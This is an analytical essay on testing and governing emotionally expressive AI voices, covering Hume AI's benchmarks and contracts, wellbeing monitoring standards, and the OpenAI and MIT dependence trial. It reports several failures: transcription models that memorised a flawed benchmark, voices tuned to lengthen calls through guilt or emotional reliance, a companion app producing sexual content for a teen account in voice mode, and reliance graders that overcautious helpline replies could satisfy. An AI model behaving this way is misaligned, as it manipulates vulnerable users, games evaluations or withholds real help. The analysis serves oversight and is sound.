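Hume AI sells EVI and the synthesiser Octave, as well as listening studies, training data, an audio judge and private evaluations, so it has reasons to favour tests on which its voices do well. There is some evidence that it hasn't rigged the results. Its open synthesiser TADA ranks 32nd of 39 on the leaderboard in Hume AI's *Real World VoiceEQ*, with a score of 0.48 against 0.92 for the leader, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

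The choice of systems is less reassuring, because Hume AI published a poor result for a model it gives away but none for the two voice products it sells. Octave isn't on that leaderboard, and EVI isn't among the 15 speech-to-speech systems in the paper. The benchmark therefore doesn't help an operator judge EVI itself, though it has a good deal of information about EVI's rivals.

Hume AI also has business ties to other entrants. *Introducing the first audio-native decision model*, the company's home page, advertises "5 of 7" leading AI labs under the heading "Trusted by AI leaders", so Hume AI is probably ranking some of its own customers. Google DeepMind licensed Hume AI's technology and hired its founder in January 2026, and Google's models lead many of the rankings. The licence can't have directly swayed listeners' ratings, because they didn't know whose voice they were hearing. But Hume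 AI chose the situations, the questions and the way to combine the answers, and an independent group might have chosen differently.

Ayllon and colleagues argue that the answers should be reported as a profile of separate scores because a single total hides a voice system's weaknesses. The leaderboard nonetheless ranks synthesisers by one number, which combines expressivity and reliability. Further down the same page, Hume AI tells visitors "Your aggregate score is hiding something" and offers a paid service to find out what.

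These private evaluations can be more relevant to the rules than the public ranking. In a sample report on how well one synthesiser followed instructions about tone, it scored 84.9 per cent for authority but only 54.0 per cent for warmth. A customer could commission the same breakdown for replies to bereaved callers. However, only that customer receives the results, so a developer could learn that its voice performs badly on these replies and not disclose it.

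A subtler danger is that a voice trained to get high ratings from Audio Decision could score better on a benchmark with similar questions and listeners without becoming any better for real callers. Hume AI suggests using Audio Decision's ratings in reinforcement learning, and it says that tens of millions of human judgments both informed Real World VoiceEQ and helped to train Audio Decision.

In Hume AI's speech recognition research, Ayllon and colleagues tested 11 transcription models on a public benchmark that contained errors. Most showed signs of having learned the benchmark. Some reproduced its mistaken transcripts even where the audio differed, and some supplied words the testers had silenced in the audio.

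Their remedy is to keep test recordings secret from developers. Secrecy protects the test from the companies being tested, but it makes the company running the test harder to check, particularly if that company also sells a competing voice. A university or standards body could hold the secret recordings, recruit the listeners and publish old sets as it retires them. Until one does, outsiders can at least check the ranking by asking their own listeners to judge the audio samples that Hume AI provides with its full results. They would have to make new recordings to learn whether any of these voices sounds right after someone discloses self-harm.

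## Testing whether the voice is good for its users

Listeners can judge whether a voice sounds right after someone discloses self-harm, but not whether that person is better a month later. A companion app could score well for tone on every clip while its users saw their friends less. Measuring these effects requires following users over time, ideally alongside similar people who used a different voice or none.

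The Hume Initiative has published detailed standards for testing whether a voice is good for its users. They turn its principle that empathic AI must improve wellbeing into steps a developer could carry out and an auditor could check.

### What developers should measure

The Hume Initiative defines wellbeing as the experience of living a good life on balance, with comfort, health, happiness, fulfilment and as much emotional variety as the person wants. It considers many measures of wellbeing adequate but none perfect, and it tells developers to combine several so that a gain on one doesn't hide a loss on another. It sorts the measures into three tiers.

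| Tier | What people report | What others can observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1: day to day | Present emotions, such as calm, interest, anxiety or shame; answers to mental health questionnaires | Laughter, tone of voice, facial expression and language that suit the setting; self-harm, substance abuse and antisocial behaviour |
| 2: longer term | Emotions over the past day, week or month; satisfaction with life; willingness to help others | Illness and sleep; progress at school, at work or towards other goals; job loss, poverty or imprisonment; accurate beliefs |
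| 3: less direct | Satisfaction with the product; renewed consent after a full reminder of the risks | Pupil size, sweating and heart rate |

The Initiative advises developers to ask about emotions in the days or weeks after use where they can, because immediate and later effects may differ. This would help with the companion that sounds hurt at bedtime, whose user might feel tender when the call ends but tired and resentful a few days later.

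A voice company could still technically meet these standards without learning much. Tone of voice counts as a Tier 1 measure, so the company could run its own prosody software on users' speech, add a satisfaction rating and a renewed consent form, and report three measures. None of them measures how users feel after the call. The list also omits dependence on the product, the harm people fear most from a companion. Loneliness could come under the questionnaires about community and relationships, if the developer chose one that covered it.

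The Initiative also wants developers to test for cause and effect before they deploy an algorithm, using standard experiments such as A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. Monitoring alone can't replace these experiments. If users of a gentle voice report an average mood of 3.6 out of 5, that score doesn't show what they would have reported without the voice.

*Beyond Words* (2026), a study of three voice assistants, illustrates how much a result can depend on what it is compared with. People rated their mood at 5.22 on average with one assistant and at about 3.8 with each of the others. The higher-rated assistant had left their mood almost unchanged from beforehand, while the other two had made them feel worse, so comparing the assistants only with each other makes the first seem to cheer people up. The ratings describe mood around a session, so they can't show how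 anyone felt after weeks of use.

### How much monitoring each product needs

The amount of monitoring depends on the number of daily users and the product's risk level. A product is low-risk if its area of application is low-risk and people use it for under 30 minutes a day on average. It is medium-risk if the area is medium-risk or average use is 30 minutes to an hour, and high-risk if the area is high-risk or average use is above an hour. Every number in the table is a minimum, and the developer has to choose the users at random.

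| Daily users | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Informed consent only | 1 measure; every user, weekly | 1 Tier 1 measure; every user, weekly |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 measure; 20 users, weekly | 1 Tier 1 measure; 40 users, weekly | 2 measures, one from Tier 1; every user, weekly |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 Tier 1 measure; 50 users, weekly | 2 measures, one from Tier 1; 100 users, daily | 3 measures, one from Tier 1; 500 users, daily |
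| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2 measures, one from Tier 1; 200 users, weekly | 3 measures, one from Tier 1; 300 users, daily | 4 measures, two from Tier 1; 1,000 users, daily; public results |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2 measures, one from Tier 1; 400 users, daily | 3 measures, two from Tier 1; 1,000 users, daily; public results | 4 measures, two from Tier 1 and another from Tier 1 or 2; 4,000 users, daily; public results |
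| Over 1 million | 2 Tier 1 measures; 2,000 users, daily; public results | 3 measures, two from Tier 1; 5,000 users, daily; public results | 4 measures, two from Tier 1 and another from Tier 1 or 2; 10,000 users, daily; public results |

A language tutor with 50,000 daily users who talk to it for 45 minutes on average seems to be medium-risk, unless tutoring counts as a high-risk area. The company must therefore track three measures in 300 users every day and may keep the results private. If average use rises above an hour, it must track four measures in 1,000 users and publish anonymised results.

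Average minutes are a sensible way to set the level of risk, but they can hide the users who most need attention. Suppose 45,000 of the 50,000 users talk for five minutes a day and the other 5,000 talk for three hours. The average is 22.5 minutes, so the product can qualify as low-risk. The company then needs to check only 200 people a week, about 20 of whom will be heavy users.

The standards also sample only current users, so the figures leave out people who gave up the tutor because it made them miserable, as well as people who no longer need it. An auditor would want the company to contact some of the people who left.

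No company appears to have published results under these standards. Hume AI required every commercial application of its services to follow the Initiative's guidelines, so any large enough customer should have published results. OpenAI never agreed to the guidelines, but ChatGPT's voice feature probably has well over a million daily users, and the Initiative would want public results from a product of that size even if the risk were low. ImpactBench, a project by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, the University of Southern California and Berkeley, claims that no widely adopted framework measures whether AI benefits its users. Its own benchmark will use simulated users, which can reveal harmful replies but have no wellbeing to measure.

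### What a sample of 300 can detect

Suppose the language tutor's company randomly gives half of its users a plain voice and half an expressive one, then compares their wellbeing. The smallest difference it could reliably detect is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/*n*)

where *n* is the number of people measured in each group and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the company an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

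| People measured in a day | In each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (medium risk) | 150 | 0.32 SD |
| 1,000 (high risk) | 500 | 0.18 SD |

On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.73, these differences are about 0.24 and 0.13 points. The Initiative says its figures apply to an application "or condition of an A/B test", which could mean 300 people in each group. With groups that size, a test of the medium-risk product could detect a difference as small as 0.23 SD.

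A company can detect much smaller differences by combining days. Over four weeks, 300 people a day gives 8,400 answers, mostly from different people. The detectable difference falls to about 0.06 SD, as long as users keep the same voice throughout and its effect stays roughly constant.

But even a month of answers could miss serious harm to a few people. If 1,000 of the 50,000 users (2 per cent) became badly dependent on the tutor and their wellbeing fell by one standard deviation, the overall average would fall by only 0.02 SD. A typical day's sample would contain six of these people and 294 others, so their answers would barely affect the average. The company would be more likely to notice the harm if it sampled its heaviest users separately and reported how many people scored very badly, as well as the average.

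### The OpenAI and MIT trial

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's voice in 2024, it said it intended to "further study the potential for emotional reliance", as Tom's Guide reported. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that followed, which OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

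The researchers enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States, asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid those who finished $100. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal one such as how history shaped technology. Each of the nine resulting groups ended with about 109 people.

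A short written prompt produced each voice style. The engaging voice had to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express its feelings openly, and reflect the user's emotions when that felt right. The neutral voice had to be formal and efficient and keep the same tone whatever the user's emotional state. Software that rates emotion in speech scored the engaging voice as happier than the neutral one.

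These prompts changed the model's words as well as its tone. It made empathetic remarks in 43 per cent of its messages with the engaging voice and 29 per cent with the neutral one. The trial therefore compares two personalities and can't show how the same words would have affected users in a different tone. The engaging prompt also combined expressive speech, some emotional mimicry and claims to have feelings, which the published rules treat separately.

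The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire:

- **Loneliness**, from 1 to 4.
- **Socialisation** with family and friends, from 0 to 5.
- **Emotional dependence** on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I always need the chatbot to be available".
- **Problematic use**, from 1 to 5, such as losing sleep or lying about time spent with the chatbot.

Most participants had so little dependence that it could hardly decrease. After a week of use, the average score was 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both close to the minimum. The researchers used those scores as the baseline, so the baseline included any dependence that formed in the first week.

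### Small effects of voice

The table shows how much the final scores for each voice differed from those for text. The researchers adjusted for starting scores, age, gender, type of conversation and time spent with the chatbot. The last column shows the engaging voice's effect divided by the spread of starting scores, assuming the spread reported in the paper is a standard deviation.

| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | Engaging voice, in SD |
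|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.040 | −0.034 | −0.04 |
| Socialisation | +0.012 | +0.030 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.074 | −0.114 | −0.16 |
| Problematic use | −0.029 | −0.041 | −0.12 |

Most of these differences favour voice, and Fang and colleagues report that all except those for socialisation are statistically significant. But the effects are small, and neither of the one-day samples in the tutor example could reliably detect even the largest of them.

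The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance suggests. The regression lists 981 people but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is what five rows of data per person would give. Five rows from one person contain much less information than rows from five people, so the margins of error are probably too narrow. If they should be a little over twice as wide, only the engaging voice's effects on dependence and problematic use remain significant, the latter barely. An exploratory analysis in the same paper, with wider margins of error, also found lower dependence and problematic use with the engaging voice but almost no difference in loneliness. In another model, which used all the weekly answers and accounted for repeated answers from the same person, neither voice had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

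The engaging voice may have led to slightly less dependence than text, but the trial gives no good reason to think either voice relieved loneliness. Comparing the two voices with each other is more useful for choosing between a plain and an expressive voice. Their dependence scores differed by only 0.04 points (about 0.05 SD), too little for this trial to distinguish from chance.

Another problem is that the adjustment for time compares users as if they had all spent the same amount of time. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. If an engaging voice does harm partly by keeping people talking, the adjustment removes some of that harm from the result. An operator deciding whether to release the voice needs to know its whole effect, including that of the extra minutes.

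Dropout could also have distorted the comparison. Only 39 per cent of those who enrolled completed the trial, and the researchers excluded people who missed three days in a row, sent few messages or used the wrong mode. If the neutral voice drove away people who badly wanted comfort, the results would make it look safer than it was.

Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether anyone would have been better off without a chatbot. Over the trial, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

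One exploratory finding deserves another test. The engaging voice's advantage over text was larger for people who were already dependent after the first week. The paper's estimates were about 0.06 points for someone at the bottom of the dependence scale and 0.32 for someone who scored 3. This could mean that an expressive voice satisfies such people sooner, but few participants scored that high.

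The study also found that participants who heard a voice that sounded like the opposite gender to their own ended up lonelier, by 0.17 points, and more dependent, by 0.16. Both differences are larger than any effect of the engaging style. The researchers assigned the male-sounding and female-sounding voices equally within each voice group, so self-selection is an unlikely explanation. But they tested many such relationships, and some will appear by chance.

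### People who use the voice most

Longer daily use was associated with worse scores on all four outcomes. For each standard deviation of extra use, dependence was 0.106 points higher, nearly offsetting the engaging voice's 0.114-point advantage. Loneliness was 0.034 points higher and socialisation 0.054 lower. With longer use, socialisation fell and problematic use rose more steeply for the neutral voice than for text. The engaging voice did not differ significantly from text on either trend.

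People weren't randomly assigned to talk for longer or shorter times, so these figures can't show that long use caused the harm. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to see friends less.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at heavy users. In the trial, the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most came to socialise significantly less and became significantly more dependent on it. The most common condition in this group was the engaging voice with no set topic, even though an engaging voice could look slightly protective when averaged across all participants.

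Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged only 27.65 minutes a day with ChatGPT, just below the 30 minutes at which a product stops being low-risk under the Hume Initiative's thresholds. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about people who talk to a companion for two hours every evening.

The same paper analyses ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI ran 25 automatic classifiers on the transcripts, not the audio, of more than three million conversations to look for signs such as pet names, affection and requests for support. The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's speech-to-speech service at the time.

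In an early sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of these emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But in the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, the difference disappeared, and some signs were more common in text. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. In the early sample, the signs were also slightly more frequent in the older, chain-based voice mode than in the more expressive Advanced Voice Mode, so the expressive sound is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

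Most heavy users rarely showed any given sign. Among the top tenth, some signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time the signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group of users. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the increase. Phang and colleagues warn that harm to such a small group may not show up in platform-wide averages or samples. This is also the main weakness of the Hume Initiative's monitoring table.

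### Trials with other comparisons

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) later returned to the 981 people in the 28-day study and looked at whom they would prefer to talk to about personal matters, which the four questionnaires had missed. Daily conversations shifted their preference from people towards AI only when the conversations were personal.

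In the original analysis, personal conversations were associated with slightly lower dependence on the chatbot than open-ended ones. A company that measured only dependence might have concluded that its product was good for users while it was gradually replacing their friends as confidants. This is good support for the Hume Initiative's insistence on several measures, although people may state a preference in a questionnaire without changing whom they call.

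Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then were randomly assigned to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Participants rated the AI's support above a person's only if they had chosen AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one later, even if they had originally asked for a person. A bank or clinic that answers every call with an empathic voice could similarly change callers' preferences, but the experiments used text, so they don't show whether a voice would have a larger effect.

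Some trials have the comparisons that the OpenAI and MIT study lacked. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without it. In other experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

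In a study of daily texting, a chatbot companion reduced loneliness less than a randomly chosen human peer did. However, the people in the human group had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Together these trials suggest that a companion can be better than nothing for a few weeks. They don't isolate the effect of the voice, and a result for a wellness app may not apply to a companion whose maker profits from longer calls.

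Observational research on longer use is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing and linked this to less contact with other people. The direction of causation is uncertain here too, because people who are losing touch with friends have more reason to keep an AI companion.

Trials can also test more than two versions of a personality. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment over 20 daily sessions with models that sought or avoided a relationship with the user. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary the strength of this tendency, as a drug trial varies the dose. A voice developer could vary warmth in the same way. If dependence rose only at the most expressive settings, the developer could keep a moderately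 warm voice.

### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI checks for emotional reliance before launch by grading the model's replies, which is much faster than tracking users over time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on the evaluation introduced with the October 2025 update to GPT-5. OpenAI chose difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, so the lower score doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies were harmful. The addendum doesn't mention audio.

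In the GPT-Live tests of July 2026, OpenAI turned its artificial prompts into synthetic speech and gave the model the audio, though it transcribed real users' recordings before generating replies. The audio tests check whether the model behaves safely when someone speaks to it, but a synthetic speaker may not sound as lonely or desperate as a real one.

OpenAI doesn't say that either test graded how the replies sounded. Human testers also probed the models for emotional reliance, and OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes. It doesn't say how those testers judged tone.

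These scores count replies that go too far but don't penalise coldness, so a model could score well by giving every lonely user a helpline number. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, calls for measuring both harm and excessive refusal. A voice evaluation that did this would fail a flat, hurried condolence as well as a possessive goodbye.

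Even a perfect score for replies wouldn't show that users were well. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, a classifier flagged the engaging voice for ignoring users' boundaries in 14 per cent of messages, compared with 3 per cent for text, perhaps partly because a voice can interrupt. Yet people who used that voice reported slightly less dependence. Either the classifier measured the wrong thing or the harm didn't appear on that questionnaire within four weeks, and grading more replies wouldn't settle which.

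### A trial of tone alone

A randomised trial could isolate the effect of tone by having the same language model write every reply and a separate synthesiser speak it in either a plain or an expressive voice. The conversations would diverge as users responded to what they heard, but tone would have caused that divergence, so it would count as part of the result. Some participants should have no voice assistant, and the researchers should keep following people who stop using theirs.

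Such a trial would need about 5,200 people in each voice group to detect a difference in dependence as small as the 0.04 points between the engaging and neutral voices. Adjusting for people's starting scores could roughly halve that number. A larger effect among heavy users would be easier to detect, but only if the trial recruited enough of them.

A company with millions of users could find these people easily, but it shouldn't enrol them without asking. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and choose to join. Routine A/B tests often skip this step. The Hume Initiative asks only that such tests follow applicable standards of research ethics, although its consent principle suggests that companies should ask users first.

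Volunteers may differ from other users, and a trial that depends on them will cost more. OpenAI and MIT paid $100 to each person who finished. At that rate, paying two voice groups of 2,600 people each would cost about $520,000, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's grant programme.

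## Contracts, outside checks and law

A company does not have to run that trial or follow any of the guidelines unless a contract or statute requires it. Hume AI is the best example to examine because it had ties to an ethics initiative, a full set of customer contracts and, until November 2026, an empathic voice interface that other businesses could build on.

### How the guidelines bound Hume AI's customers

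Hume AI's main ethical rule, set out in its developer documentation, required all commercial applications that used its APIs to follow the Hume Initiative's guidelines. The APIs connect customers' software to the company's models. The index of Hume AI's *Documentation* still listed the page with this rule in July 2026.

The 5 October edition of Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) never mentions the Initiative, but it could still make the Initiative's guidelines binding. Clause 17.4 incorporates any "terms, policies, rules, or guidelines" that apply to the service and that the company posts on it or links to. The documentation page fits that description fairly well, since it was on a Hume AI website and applied to every API.

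An operator accused of a breach could argue that the guidelines were never part of its contract. Under clause 17.1, the contract includes only other agreements that the terms "expressly" incorporate, and a general reference to anything the company may have posted may not meet that test. If the operator had signed a separate order with Hume AI, that order would also override the standard terms wherever the two conflicted. The better reading is that the guidelines bound customers for as long as the page stayed up, but they are a weak deterrent because this takes so much argument to establish.

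Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) is easier to enforce because it expressly supplements the terms. It bans impersonating people without permission, cloning voices without clear consent, encouraging self-harm and exploiting children, among many other things. It has no rule on emotional delivery or engagement. The table applies each document to the companion that sounds hurt when an adult user says good night.

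| Document | Closest provision | Does it cover the hurt goodbye? |
|---|---|---|
| The Initiative's guidelines | No optimising for engagement | Yes, if the company trained or chose the voice to lengthen calls |
| Acceptable-use policy, July 2025 | No "undermining human dignity" | Arguably; a ban on compromising children's wellbeing is clearer if the user is a child |
| Terms, October 2026 | No action that "risks harm to others" | Arguably, if someone can show a risk of harm |

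Only the guidelines deal with the company's reason for choosing the tone, and they are the document with the weakest place in the contract.

The policy requires customers to disclose that they are using an AI agent, but it doesn't specify when, how often, or in what tone. In 2024, a Hume AI product manager had described a stricter rule for phone calls, telling ntietz that the company required both disclosure and written informed consent from people who would talk to EVI. When ntietz tried EVI in Hume AI's playground, it didn't identify itself as an AI until asked, though people using the playground already know they are talking to one.

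The same product manager said that Hume AI vetted all use of its APIs, and ntietz wondered how it could keep doing so as the customer base grew. According to Hume AI's *Pricing* page in September 2026, businesses could sign up online for any plan from a free one to one at $500 a month, and only the largest customers were asked to get in touch. Hume AI may still check customers after they sign up, but neither its terms nor its acceptable-use policy describes such a check.

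The pricing page also recommended the plans for "engaging your audience, creating customer loyalty, and driving sales". The plans covered ordinary speech synthesis as well as EVI, and the slogan doesn't show that the models were trained for those goals. Even so, a customer who read that page first would not have expected the guidelines to treat engagement and sales as improper uses of emotion.

### What Hume AI could enforce

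Hume AI may end a customer's access "at any time for any reason or no reason". To do so, it would not have had to prove that a companion sounded hurt, or even that the guidelines were part of the contract. But Hume AI has no duty to use this power. Neither the terms nor the policy commits the company to publishing its decisions, so outsiders can't tell how many customers it refused or suspended.

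Hume AI was also well placed to listen to calls, because EVI's audio passed through its service. Its documentation explained how to retrieve past conversations and reconstruct their audio. Customers gave the company a perpetual licence to use their data to train and improve its products, but the terms contain no promise to review calls for harm, and clause 7.5 limits the monitoring of usage data to anonymised statistics.

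Hume AI built a 30-minute session limit into EVI, so this limit needed no enforcement. It would have interrupted a companion designed to keep someone talking all evening, although operators could start a new session that kept the context of the previous one. Such a technical limit is crude, but it applies to every customer, including those who never read the guidelines.

Another clause bars customers from using the service with "Prohibited Data", which includes patient information covered by US health-privacy law and the special categories of data in EU privacy law, such as information about a person's health. This excludes many of the conversations that most need a rule about tone. A European user who tells a companion about self-harm is disclosing health information, so the operator may have broken the terms no matter how well the voice replied. Hume AI disclaims all liability for the data.

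No operator can stop callers from mentioning an illness, so the clause protects Hume AI more than it protects callers. Larger customers may have had different terms. The pricing page listed compliance with HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, as a feature of the Enterprise plan, but under the standard terms the service isn't intended to meet its requirements.

The contract is between Hume AI and the operator, and no clause lets a caller enforce the guidelines. If a third party brings a claim over the operator's misuse of the service, the operator must cover Hume AI's costs. Hume AI's own liability to the operator is capped at a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. These terms give operators a financial reason to be careful, but only about harm that a caller can trace to the voice and afford to litigate.

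### A ban on publishing test results

Customers and researchers might check the service if the supplier doesn't, but clause 4.2(g) forbids them to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Service", and clause 4.2(h) forbids security tests. The confidentiality clause goes further and treats any performance information about the service as Hume AI's secret. An operator that discovered the voice sounded cheerful after users disclosed self-harm could stop using it, but couldn't warn other operators without risking a breach of contract.

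The post by ntietz is an example of what such a ban can suppress. EVI's playground displayed the emotions that Hume AI's software detected in both the user's voice and EVI's own. According to ntietz, the scores for EVI's voice included contempt whenever the conversation turned to pronouns. The product manager couldn't reproduce this, and explained that the model predicted the tone a person might use for similar words. One writer's experience proves little, but the report was specific enough for other people to test. Under the October 2026 terms, Hume AI could argue that a customer who published the same observation had disclosed performance information.

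The ban doesn't apply where the law forbids such a restriction, and customers may disclose confidential information if a law, subpoena or court order requires it. A regulator can therefore obtain information that customers can't give a journalist. The ban also looks bad because Hume AI publishes rankings of its rivals' voices. The company may reasonably have feared sloppy or hostile tests, but it could have addressed that by asking testers to publish their methods and recordings.

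### After the closure of EVI

Whether the guidelines still bind EVI's operators is now largely a historical question. Hume AI announced that it would end access to EVI and its text-to-speech service at 12:01 a.m. on 13 November 2026. By 16 November, the front page of its documentation, *Audio Decisions API*, described only the product that judges recordings. Hume AI no longer sells a conversational voice, though it offers expression-measurement services, and its open synthesiser, TADA, doesn't depend on the closed API.

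The old requirement covered all commercial applications of Hume AI's APIs, so as worded it would include the new ones. Neither the October terms nor the new front page repeats it. Until Hume AI clarifies whether the requirement still applies, a customer who uses Audio Decisions to pick the voice that keeps callers talking longest can't be sure whether it is breaking a rule.

The closure also destroyed evidence. Hume AI warned customers that it would permanently delete any data in their accounts after 13 November. If a user complains next year about a companion that EVI powered in 2025, a regulator will probably need the operator's own copy of the call. Transcripts are small and easy to keep, so they are more likely to survive than the audio.

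Operators that moved to another supplier came under that supplier's rules instead. Hume AI's contract did not require them to keep following the Initiative's guidelines.

### What other suppliers forbid

MorphCast has a better-drafted contract, but its software infers emotion from faces, not voices, so its terms are useful mainly as a model. Under its *Terms Of Use* (2026), a customer accepts the company's ethical code by creating an account. The table compares the two suppliers.

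| | Hume AI, standard terms and policy | MorphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical rules | A general clause takes in posted guidelines | The customer expressly accepts a named ethical code |
| Manipulation | No general rule | No manipulative techniques that materially distort behaviour |
| Notice to users | Disclose the use of AI agents | Before analysis starts, disclose it and the right to refuse or stop it |
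| Information from customers | No duty to explain their use on request | Must explain their use on request and help with inquiries into complaints |
| Published tests | Forbidden | Forbidden without written consent |

MorphCast's clause requiring operators to supply information matters most. Its software runs on the user's own device and sends the company no images, so MorphCast can't watch for misuse and has to ask operators. Hume AI received the audio, but its terms gave it no right to ask about an operator's purpose. A voice company could easily add MorphCast's clause to its own terms and require operators to disclose any target, such as session length, that they used to choose a voice.

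The large voice suppliers' policies are closer to general rules against abuse. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities and bans subliminal techniques meant to deceive or harm. Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, revised in December 2024, and ElevenLabs' prohibited-use policy focus more on fraud, harmful content and deceptive impersonation.

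OpenAI's wording is broad enough to cover a hurt-sounding voice that makes customers feel guilty about cancelling. But the word "manipulate" doesn't specify which sounds are unacceptable, and the operator could reply that it had only asked for a warm voice. Microsoft's ban on subliminal techniques doesn't clearly apply, because a caller can hear a sigh even without knowing the reason for it. A rule against impersonation wouldn't help either, since the companion has its own voice.

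Suppliers sometimes act against customers who misuse a voice. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account used to fake President Biden's voice in a robocall urging New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. Conditions for enforcement were unusually good because thousands of people had received the call, everyone knew whose voice it imitated, and outside experts could analyse the recording. There seems to be no comparable public case over emotional delivery. An AI companion that sounds hurt speaks to one person at a time, and most of those people don't suspect there is anything to report.

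### Who else can check

Certification would be one way to check a voice before release. The Emotional AI Lab presents IEEE 7014.1, the recommended practice for AI partners, as something to "build and audit against", but mentions no scheme for certifying products. IEEE runs a certification programme for AI ethics, CertifAIEd, with criteria including transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. A CertifAIEd certificate wouldn't show that anyone had assessed a voice against the standards on emulated empathy.

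An auditor could still use the documents. IEEE offers the older standard, 7014, free for personal use, and the lab offers 7014.1 free to read. But because 7014.1 consists of recommendations, an audit would list the company's departures from good practice and its reasons for them, without a natural pass mark. A company that chose 50 of its best calls could do well with an honest auditor, so the auditor should pick calls at random from the complete log and make some of its own.

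Emotional AI Lab also suggests that courts could cite 7014.1 as evidence of reasonable design. In a lawsuit, a bereaved user's lawyer might ask why a company ignored published advice on dependency, and could seek its prompts, test results and audio. This could become the most effective use of a voluntary standard, but it would come after the harm and only if the company had kept the recordings.

Product reviewers can test a service without the company's cooperation. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) examined Character.AI, a platform for companion characters, with advice from two doctors at a Stanford mental health laboratory. The reviewers created accounts modelled on teenagers and adults and tried to provoke harms including sexual misconduct, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. They rated the risk to under-18s unacceptable.

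The review's most relevant finding is that Character.AI's added protections for teenagers, which often blocked harmful replies in text, seemed to disappear when some testers switched to voice mode. In one spoken conversation, a character engaged in sexual behaviour with an account modelled on a 14-year-old, even though the tester had been explicit about age. Only some testers had this experience, so the review can't show how often it happened, and Character.AI may have changed the product since. But the finding is good evidence that a company can't assume its rules for text will work in speech.

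The review is less informative about how the voice sounded. Character.AI saved spoken conversations as text in the chat window, and Common Sense Media illustrated its findings with screenshots. Text is enough to show sexual content or dangerous advice, because the words themselves break the rule, but reviewers who want to report on tone need to record the audio and publish clips.

Prompts are the best evidence of what a company wanted. OpenAI's published sample prompts for GPT-Live included an instruction to give a small laugh after most completed thoughts, and a leaked prompt could reveal that a company had told its AI companion to sound jealous. Prompts are weaker evidence of what users heard, and a prompt may contain nothing suspicious if the model learned to sound hurt during training.

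Regulators can demand both kinds of evidence. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they made money from engagement and how they tested for harm before and after release, with particular attention to children and teenagers. Those questions directly concern the purpose of a voice, which no caller or reviewer can observe. Such an inquiry doesn't establish that any company broke the law.

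| Who checks | What they can hear | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A caller | Their own calls | Other people's calls, the prompt and the company's targets |
| The operator | Every call it records | How the supplier trained the voice |
| The supplier | Calls that pass through its service | Why the operator chose the tone |
| A certifier | Recordings the company provides | Recordings it withholds |
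| A product reviewer | Their own test calls | Rare failures and long relationships |
| A reader of a leaked prompt | Nothing | Whether the voice followed the prompt |
| A regulator | Recordings it can demand | Anything the company has deleted |

Several of these checkers would have to listen to thousands of calls. Hume AI's Audio Decisions model, which takes up to five minutes of audio at a time, could help them find the suspicious ones. But Hume AI's terms allow customers to use its services only for their own applications, not on behalf of third parties. Under that wording, an independent auditor who screened another company's calls for a fee would need a special agreement.

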